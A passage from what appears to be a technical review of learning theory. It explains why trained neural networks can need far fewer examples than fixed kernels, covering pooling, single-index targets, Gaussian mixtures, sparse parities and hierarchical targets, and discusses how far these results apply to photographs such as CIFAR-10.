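Weight sharing and pooling do not change the exponent. A kernel that treats each position separately has to learn the same function once per position, so its error depends on n divided by the number of patches. Favero and colleagues are right about the rate when they conclude that locality, not weight sharing, is the main source of the convolutional advantage. But a 32 by 32 pixel image has about 1,000 overlapping patches, and a thousandfold saving in data would matter a great deal in practice.

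The calculation uses a non-rigorous method from statistical physics and assumes that inputs are spread evenly over a simple space. In simulations with up to 8,192 examples, the measured exponents matched the formula even when the inputs had other distributions. Favero and colleagues also tested kernels of this type on real photographs and labels, using pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. As predicted, errors fell faster for kernels with smaller patches as training examples were added, but the formula does not give the exact exponents for photographs, which are far from evenly spread.

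Adlam and colleagues found steeper learning curves for convolutional kernels than for the fully connected one, which is consistent with these results. The Myrtle kernel had the steepest curve, but this does not contradict the claim that pooling leaves the exponent unchanged, because the Myrtle kernel differs from their unpooled convolutional kernel in depth as well as pooling.

The exponent depends on the kernel's patch size s, not the target's patch size t. If the target uses 3 neighbouring values and the kernel compares patches of 9, the kernel learns at the slow rate for 9, because a fixed kernel cannot learn to ignore the irrelevant values as a trained network can. In Mori and Weber's model, a convolutional network with filters of the right size recovers the target from a number of examples proportional to D, the number of features at each position. If the filters are too large, it needs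 only about log D times as many examples.

In the same model, the data saved by weight sharing in trained networks can be calculated exactly. If the positions are uncorrelated, a locally connected network follows the same path through training as the convolutional one but needs P times as many examples, where P is the number of positions. The factor is the same for kernels. The relation is no longer exact when positions are correlated, as they are in photographs.

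### What pooling and depth add to a kernel

The patch kernels of Favero and colleagues have a single layer, so they can only add up contributions from separate patches. *Approximation and Learning with Deep Convolutional Models* describes the functions that kernels with more layers can fit. With one convolutional layer, these functions have the form

f(x) = Σᵤ Gᵤ(xᵤ)

where Gᵤ is the function applied to the patch at position u. Pooling controls how much Gᵤ can vary with position. Without pooling, the functions at neighbouring positions can be unrelated. The wider the pooling window, the more the norm of f grows if Gᵤ changes quickly from one position to the next, and a larger norm means that the kernel needs more examples. Global pooling allows only a single function for all positions.

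A second layer adds functions that depend on several patches at once. If it uses a quadratic kernel, f becomes a sum of terms Gᵤᵥ(xᵤ, xᵥ), each of which depends on a pair of patches. For a pattern made of an eye and a nose, pooling after the first layer makes the kernel less sensitive to small changes in the distance between them, and pooling after the second makes it less sensitive to shifts of the whole face.

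Experiments on CIFAR-10 show how much these combinations of patches contribute. The kernels below all use 3 by 3 patches and the same first layer, and differ only in the second layer.

| Second layer | Patches combined | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | one at a time | 80.9% |
| Quadratic | up to 2 | 86.9% |
| Cubic | up to 3 | 87.7% |
| Exponential | any number | 87.9% |

Pairs of patches add 6 points, triples add 0.8, and larger combinations add almost nothing. Depth brings no such gain in fully connected kernels. Favero cites a proof that the kernels of deep and shallow fully connected ReLU networks have the same kind of eigenvalues, and therefore the same preference for smooth functions.

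The paper on deep convolutional kernels also derives bounds for a target that sums one function g over all pairs of patches. With p positions, n examples and unrelated patches, the bound on the error beyond the unavoidable noise is proportional to the following quantities:

| First pooling | Second pooling | Size of second-layer patches | Bound | Relative size for p = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | whole signal | p^2.5/√n | 1,024 |
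| none | global | whole signal | p²/√n | 256 |
| global | global | whole signal | p/√n | 16 |
| global | either | one position | 1/√n | 1 |

The last design does best because the target doesn't depend on where the two patches are, or even on the distance between them. If that distance mattered, global pooling after the first layer would discard it. These are upper bounds, so they show that pooling is enough to learn from few examples, but not that a kernel without pooling must do as badly as the first row suggests.

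Favero's thesis extends the analysis of learning rates to deep convolutional kernels. These kernels have patterns at several scales, from the small patches of the first layer to the whole image at the top, so they can adapt to the target. If the target depends only on small patches, the rate depends on the size of those patches, even though the kernel could also fit functions of the whole image. The one-layer kernel can't adapt this way because its rate is set by a patch size chosen beforehand.

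### Whether photographs fit the assumptions

All of these savings assume that the target has the structure built into the architecture. When it does not, that structure can make learning impossible. In simulations by Favero and colleagues, more examples stopped reducing the error when the kernel's patches were smaller than the target's, or when the kernel used the same function at every position but the target used a different one at each.

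The results also depend on assumptions about the inputs. The first step of the rotation proof requires a distribution of inputs that does not change under rotation. Photographs do not meet this condition, since rotating a photograph's vector of pixel values produces something that looks like noise. Fully connected networks still have the rotation symmetry on photographs, but the proof does not show that they need d² examples to recognise a cat, because some regularity that survives rotation might make the task easier. Pooling saves the most data when patches at different positions are unrelated, and nearby patches in photographs are often similar.

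The direct tests on images vary in how realistic they are. Li and colleagues used real photographs with an artificial label, and Mei and colleagues created the shift invariance by moving the digits around. The comparisons of patch sizes and of second layers used real CIFAR-10 labels. They support the claim that local patches and combinations of a few patches suit photographs, but they do not show that the function from photographs to labels is a sum of terms that each depend on one or a few patches. The best of these kernels still misclassifies more than a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images.

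Photographs may also contain structure that these kernels cannot use efficiently. Objects consist of parts at several scales, so a label can depend nonlinearly on distant regions of the picture. Favero's thesis studies this case with a target drawn from a deep convolutional kernel and a learner whose kernel has exactly the same architecture. Even under these ideal conditions, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the size of the input. Favero concludes that fixed kernels cannot explain how networks learn hierarchical tasks, and that an explanation must involve feature learning.

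## Proofs that learning the representation reduces the data needed

The proofs that training the representation saves examples mostly concern labels that depend on only a few directions of a high-dimensional input. The simplest case is a *single-index* target,

f(x) = g(w · x)

where w is one unknown direction and g is an unknown function of one variable. Anyone who knew w could ignore the rest of x and fit g from a modest number of examples. A fixed kernel has the same features whatever the labels are, so it cannot favour w over any other direction.

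### Why a fixed kernel needs so many examples

Suppose that the inputs lie evenly on a sphere in d dimensions and that the kernel depends only on x · x′, as the tangent kernel of a fully connected network does. By symmetry, all patterns of the same polynomial degree l then have the same eigenvalue. Kernel regression learns patterns in order of their eigenvalues, so it needs enough examples to learn all the patterns of degree l before it can learn any particular one. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, give their number as

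((2l + d − 2) / l) × C(l + d − 3, l − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. For fixed l, this grows in proportion to d^l. With d = 1,000, there are 1,000 patterns of degree 1, 500,499 of degree 2 and about 167 million of degree 3.

This is why the standard kernel of Mei and colleagues learned its target one degree at a time. *When do neural networks outperform kernel methods?* (Misiakiewicz, 2022) points out that adding fully connected layers to the network behind the kernel does not help. The amount of data needed grows rapidly with d, which researchers call the *curse of dimensionality*.

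A network can learn from fewer examples than a kernel because an unknown direction consists of only d numbers. For the target (w · x)² with d = 1,000, and so l = 2, the kernel needs about d² = 1,000,000 examples, and a network that finds w needs about d = 1,000. Both figures leave out constants, and the network's also leaves out logarithmic factors, so the ratio of 1,000 is only approximate. The kernel's constant may be about a half, judging by the 500,499 patterns.

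The reduction in data depends on the target being simple. If the target is a degree-l polynomial with unrelated coefficients, every method has to estimate about d^l of them, and Misiakiewicz notes that networks cannot outperform kernels in this worst case.

### How training finds the direction

Each unit in the network's first layer starts with a random direction u. Its overlap with the hidden direction w is m = u · w, which is typically about 1/√d in size, or 0.03 for d = 1,000. Training helps only if the gradient turns u towards w.

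For normally distributed inputs, we can see when it does by writing g as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which begin He₁(z) = z, He₂(z) = z² − 1 and He₃(z) = z³ − 3z. The average of He_j(u · x) He_j(w · x) is j! m^j, so if the lowest non-constant term in g has degree p, the pull towards w starts out proportional to m^(p−1). For p = 1 the initial pull does not depend on the overlap. For p = 2 it is proportional to 0.03 and grows as the unit turns, and for p = 3 it is proportional to only 0.001.

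Theorists call p the *information exponent* of the target. According to *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), gradient descent that uses each example once needs about d^(p−1) examples to find w when p is above 2. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) proves a matching lower bound of about d^(p−1) steps for ordinary stochastic gradient descent, or d steps if p is 1 or 2. Finding w can therefore take many examples. For the target He₃(w · x) with d = 1,000, it takes about a million, though a fixed kernel would need about a billion.

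Transforming the labels can make the direction easier to find. If we square the label He₃(z), its average product with He₂(z) is 36 instead of 0, so the squared label has an information exponent of 2. The lowest exponent that any transformation can achieve is the *generative exponent*, which for a polynomial is 2 if the polynomial is even and 1 otherwise. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) shows that the number of examples needed to train a two-layer network by gradient descent can depend on the generative exponent instead of the information exponent, while kernels still need about d^q examples for a polynomial of degree q. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) proves that about d examples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for generic targets that depend on several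 directions.

A kernel method gets a similar saving if it learns the directions too, so the saving comes from learning the representation and does not require a neural network. *Learning Multi-Index Models with Hyper-Kernel Ridge Regression* (Huang, Labarrière and colleagues, 2025) uses the kernel k(Bx, Bx′), where the matrix B compresses the input to a few numbers and is fitted to the labels along with the rest of the predictor. The number of examples needed grows only polynomially with the size of the input, and its exponential part depends on the number of relevant directions divided by the smoothness of the target. Like a Recursive Feature Machine, the method learns a linear reweighting of the input, but it updates B by gradient descent on the training loss.

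### When the informative directions dominate

If kernels suffer so badly in high dimensions, why do they do well on some image tasks? Ghorbani and colleagues answer with a model in which inputs are not spread evenly. The label depends only on d₀ informative directions, along which the inputs have variance r². Along the other directions the variance is 1. They prove that the kernel's data requirement then depends on an *effective dimension*,

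d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²)

and that learning a polynomial of degree l takes about d_eff^l examples. The next table applies this to inputs of 1,024 values with 16 informative directions, the sizes used in their simulations.

| Variance along informative directions | Effective dimension | Examples for degree 2, without constants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | about 1,050,000 |
| 8 | 128 | about 16,400 |
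| 64 | 16 | 256 |

In the last row, the kernel does as well as if someone had picked out the 16 informative directions beforehand. A random unit responds mostly to the directions along which the inputs vary most. If those are the informative directions, random units are already good features, so training can improve them only a little.

For two-layer networks, Ghorbani and colleagues prove a bound on the approximation error that depends on d₀ and not on r. The bound applies to the best network of a given width, which gradient descent might not find. In their simulations, the error of trained networks did rise as the variance along the informative directions fell, though more slowly than the kernel's error, and they left the reason open.

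They tested the idea on pictures by adding noise to the high frequencies (the fine detail) of both training and test pictures. They left the low frequencies (the broad areas of light and dark) unchanged, and these held over 95% of the variation in FashionMNIST. The noise spreads the variation more evenly over all directions, so it should hurt kernels more than networks.

In one experiment, a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units learned to tell aeroplanes from cats using 10,000 greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures. Without noise, the network was 0.6 percentage points more accurate than its tangent kernel. When the noise had three times the Euclidean norm of the picture, the gap was 4.5 points. On the 2,000 test pictures, these gaps were 12 and 90 pictures. On FashionMNIST, the network and the kernels were also about equally accurate without noise, but the kernels lost accuracy much faster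 as the noise grew.

A second experiment kept the fine detail and replaced the low frequencies with random noise that had the same mean and covariance, so the labels depended on directions with little variance. The tangent kernels again performed worse than the trained networks, both for fully connected networks on FashionMNIST and for a Myrtle5 convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

Whitening also makes the variation more even, yet it raised the accuracy of the Myrtle5 kernel by eight points. This is probably because whitening enlarges detail that helps to identify the object, whereas Ghorbani and colleagues added variation that had nothing to do with the label. Kernels benefit when the directions with the most variance are also the informative ones, so making the variation more even can either help or hurt them.

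### Four clusters with two labels

Refinetti, Goldt and colleagues (2021), in *Classifying high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures*, found a similar gap in a classification task. Each input is a point from one of four clouds in D dimensions. The clouds' centres form a square in two of the dimensions, and opposite corners share a label. Random noise of standard deviation σ affects all D dimensions. If each centre is at distance 1 from the middle of the square and σ² = 0.1, someone who knew the centres would misclassify 2.5% of points.

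A two-layer network with only four hidden units comes close to this optimum with a number of examples proportional to D. During training, the units' weight vectors turn towards the four centres. Extra units do not lower the final error, but they make training more likely to reach the good solution.

To keep the error the same as the dimension D grows, kernels need a number of examples proportional to D². Refinetti and colleagues explain this with random features. A centre shifts the input of a random unit by only about 1/√D, while the noise shifts it by about σ. Over a shift as small as 1/√D, any smooth nonlinear function is almost a straight line. The random features therefore depend almost linearly on the centres' positions, and no linear classifier can separate a square whose opposite corners share a label. The curvature that would help is so small that detecting it takes about D² examples.

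When the clouds are much further apart, the nonlinearity takes effect and both methods classify almost perfectly. This agrees with the results of Ghorbani and colleagues, because the informative directions then dominate the noise.

The calculation uses methods from statistical physics and is not fully proved, but simulations in 1,000 dimensions agree with it. It assumes that the network receives a new example at every step and that its units start out slightly aligned with the centres.

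### A signal in one patch among many

In these examples, the informative directions are the same for every input, but in a photograph the object can be anywhere. Karp, Winston and colleagues (2021) study a model closer to this in *Local Signal Adaptivity*. An input has k + 1 patches. One of them, at any position, contains the pattern +w or −w, and the sign is the label. The other k patches contain random noise, with standard deviation σ = log k/√k for each value.

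A linear convolutional classifier, which applies one filter w to every patch and adds up the outputs, fails on this task. For k = 10,000, σ is about 0.09. The signal patch contributes +1 or −1 to the sum, but the noise patches together contribute a random number with a standard deviation of 9.2, so the sum has the wrong sign about 46% of the time.

A threshold solves the problem. If the network ignores every output between −0.5 and 0.5, the signal still gets through, while fewer than one input in a thousand has a noise patch that does. Karp and colleagues use a network that can learn such a threshold:

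f(X) = Σᵢ [ReLU(w · Xᵢ + b) − ReLU(−w · Xᵢ + b)]

When b is negative, a patch contributes nothing unless |w · Xᵢ| is larger than |b|. They prove that ordinary gradient training first turns w towards the true pattern and then makes b more and more negative. The error falls to 1% or less with a number of examples and steps polynomial in k.

The corresponding tangent kernel has the same patches, weight sharing and sum over positions, but its random filters fix in advance which patches get through. With any fixed number of filters, its error is at least 10% for large k. Both methods have convolutional structure, so the difference in this case comes from training.

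The lower bound is weak because it rules out only kernels with a fixed number of filters, not the infinitely wide kernel. To test whether the effect occurs in practice, Karp and colleagues shrank CIFAR-10 images to 16 by 16 pixels, placed them on 32 by 32 pixel backgrounds, and increased the background intensity. The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each method kept at the highest intensity.

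| Pictures and background | Wide ResNet | Its tangent kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Ten classes, photographs of plants | 99.0% | 69.8% |
| Four kinds of vehicle, pictures of animals in the other corners | 97.3% | 76.4% |
| Animals or vehicles, photographs of plants | 99.8% | 92.8% |
| Animals or vehicles, random noise | 96.8% | 85.5% |

These kernels came from networks of finite width. The infinitely wide kernel also lost accuracy in a smaller test on 20,000 MNIST digits with noisy backgrounds, although the kernels and the network were about equally accurate without noise.

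Shi, Wei and Liang (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, prove a stronger limit for fixed features. Each of their inputs is a mixture of patterns, k of which determine the label while the rest are background. If a linear classifier uses N fixed features and weights of total length at most B, there is a task of this kind on which its loss is at least

p (1 − √(2N) B / 2^k)

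where p is the probability that a given background pattern is present. With a million features, B = 1,000 and k = 31, the bracket is 0.999. The classifier does no better than p unless N or B grows exponentially with k, whereas a trained two-layer network of polynomial size can reach any small error. The hard tasks in this proof are ones in which the label depends on whether the number of relevant patterns is odd, which is an unlikely rule for photographs.

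### Functions built in stages

Networks also save examples by using simple functions as steps towards complicated ones. Allen-Zhu and Li (2019), in *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?*, consider targets of the form

H(x) = F(x) + α G(F(x))

where F is simple, G combines the outputs of F in a complicated way, and α is less than 1. They compare F to the 85% of CIFAR-10 pictures that the best kernels of the time classified correctly, and G(F) to the additional 11% that a ResNet could classify.

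A three-layer residual network can learn F in its first hidden layer and use the result to learn G in the second. If F consists of two linear functions of a d-dimensional input x and G is a polynomial of degree 10, the network needs only about d examples to learn most of G. A kernel has to treat G(F(x)) as a polynomial of degree 10 in all d coordinates of x.

They prove that the network's squared error falls to about α^3.9 on such targets. When G has degree k, the error of any kernel method stays above α² for some simple input distributions, even if it trains on N^(k/2) examples and the network trains on N. For α = 0.1, the network's error is about 0.00013 and the kernel method's is above 0.01.

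*Backward Feature Correction* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) extends the same argument to targets with many levels, each a quadratic function of the levels below. With L levels, the target is a polynomial of degree 2^L. A network trained with a variant of gradient descent needs a number of examples polynomial in d, while kernels need d raised to a power proportional to 2^L.

Training one layer at a time would not be enough, as a small example shows:

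x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + 0.1 (x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + x₃²)²

The lower layers should learn x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴, which the last term reuses. Trained alone, they might instead learn something like (x₁² + 0.32x₃²)² + 2x₂⁴, because that captures some of the last term. When the higher layers train at the same time, they learn the last term, and the error in the lower layers disappears. Allen-Zhu and Li call this *backward feature correction*, and they observed something similar in AlexNet. The first layer's filters had stopped improving after 80 epochs of training alone, but they improved again once the other layers began to train.

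The theorem for many levels applies to very large inputs. It requires L to grow more slowly than log log d, which is only about 2.5 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. It also assumes particular input distributions, such as normally distributed values. The theorem suggests how depth and training could work together, but its numbers do not apply to a real ResNet.

### Smooth targets and parities

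Ganguli and Constantinescu (2026) tested both sides of the comparison in *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning*. Their theory concerns functions on a circle, where the tangent kernel's eigenvalue for a wave of frequency k falls as 1/k², so the kernel learns low-frequency waves more easily than high-frequency ones.

The kernel was competitive or better on smooth targets, which were cosine waves of five low frequencies. With 50 examples of the slowest wave, a two-layer network had an error of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ and the kernel 3.4 × 10⁻⁵. With 5,000 examples, the kernel had errors of about 10⁻¹¹ and the network about 10⁻⁷.

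The network did far better on a *sparse parity*. Each input is a list of d values, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. The learner does not know which k. Always predicting 0 would give an error of about 1.

| Values in the input | Values in the product | Training examples | Kernel error | Network error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 2,000 | 0.95 | 0.005 |
| 30 | 3 | 5,000 | 0.76 | 0.00005 |
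| 30 | 4 | 5,000 | 1.07 | 0.00028 |
| 30 | 4 | 10,000 | 1.01 | 0.00000032 |
| 50 | 3 | 5,000 | 1.02 | 0.0056 |
| 50 | 4 | 5,000 | 1.09 | 0.068 |

Ganguli and Constantinescu describe the gap as four to six orders of magnitude. That fits the experiments with 30 values and at least 5,000 examples, where the network's error was about 4,000 to 3 million times smaller than the kernel's. With 50 values and a product of four, it was only 16 times smaller, because the network had just begun to learn.

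The kernel fails for the same reason as before. There are 27,405 ways to choose four values out of 30, and the kernel gives all these products the same weight, so it cannot identify the right one from 10,000 examples. Training can make the network's units put more of their weight on the four values that matter.

Their other test case was a zigzag function whose number of peaks doubles with each added layer. A network with two units per layer can represent it exactly, and they prove that the kernel needs exponentially more examples than the best possible method. However, none of their training runs recovered the function once it had about five layers. Gradient descent may therefore fail to find a small network that represents the target, and in that case the proof doesn't show that networks trained in the usual way have an advantage.

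### How far this applies to photographs

The proofs show that training can reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of thousands or more, but the gap on CIFAR-10 is far smaller. The trained Myrtle10 network made about 30% fewer errors than its matching kernel. If the kernel's error fell at the n^(−1/3) rate that Geiger and colleagues found for lazy networks on MNIST, the kernel would need about three times as many images to match the network. The rate for CIFAR-10 may well be different.

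One reason is that photographs are spread unevenly over pixel space. Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, note that the power in natural images falls roughly as 1/f² with frequency f. Ghorbani and colleagues' results on FashionMNIST allow a rough estimate of the effective dimension. Its pictures have 784 pixels, which gives 307,719 patterns of degree 2, but there are only 60,000 training pictures. If the pictures were evenly spread, the kernels could have learned little more than a linear function. But they matched the network and clearly beat the linear fit, which suggests an effective dimension of a few hundred at most.

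This also fits the finding that fully connected networks usually gain little from feature learning on unaltered photographs. The theorems about single directions and clusters concern these networks, so if photographs were like evenly spread inputs with a few hidden directions, trained fully connected networks should have beaten their kernels easily.

Photograph labels also differ from parities. When the label is a product of four values, any three of them contain no information about it. In a photograph of a dog, the ears, the fur and the snout each make "dog" more likely, so a kernel can learn a good deal from single parts and pairs. The fixed convolutional kernels did so on CIFAR-10, where nearly all of their gain from combining patches came from pairs.

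Karp and colleagues' experiments suggest that networks' advantage over kernels grows when the object is small, can appear anywhere, and has a busy background. Objects in CIFAR-10 are mostly centred and fill the frame, more so than in ImageNet, so CIFAR-10 may understate the benefit of training. Whether it does is unsettled, because exact convolutional kernels have been tested only up to Tiny ImageNet. Tasks that depend on fine detail, such as telling apart similar species of bird, should also favour networks, because fine detail accounts for little of the variation between pictures.

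Nguyen and Barbier calculate that a learner picks up the features of a two-layer target one after another as the data grow, starting with the most important. If the i-th feature's importance is proportional to 1/i, four times as much data doubles the number of features learned. They do not compare networks with kernels, but a gap between the two that depends on minor features would appear only on larger datasets. This is consistent with Göring and colleagues' finding that the gap on CIFAR-10 appears beyond about 10,000 images.

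Allen-Zhu and Li's targets are compatible with a small accuracy gap between networks and kernels, because a kernel that never learns G(F) misses only the small part of the target weighted by α. The kernel's error should then level off as the training set grows. Adlam and colleagues saw no such plateau for the Myrtle kernel, although their largest training sets consisted mostly of synthetic images.
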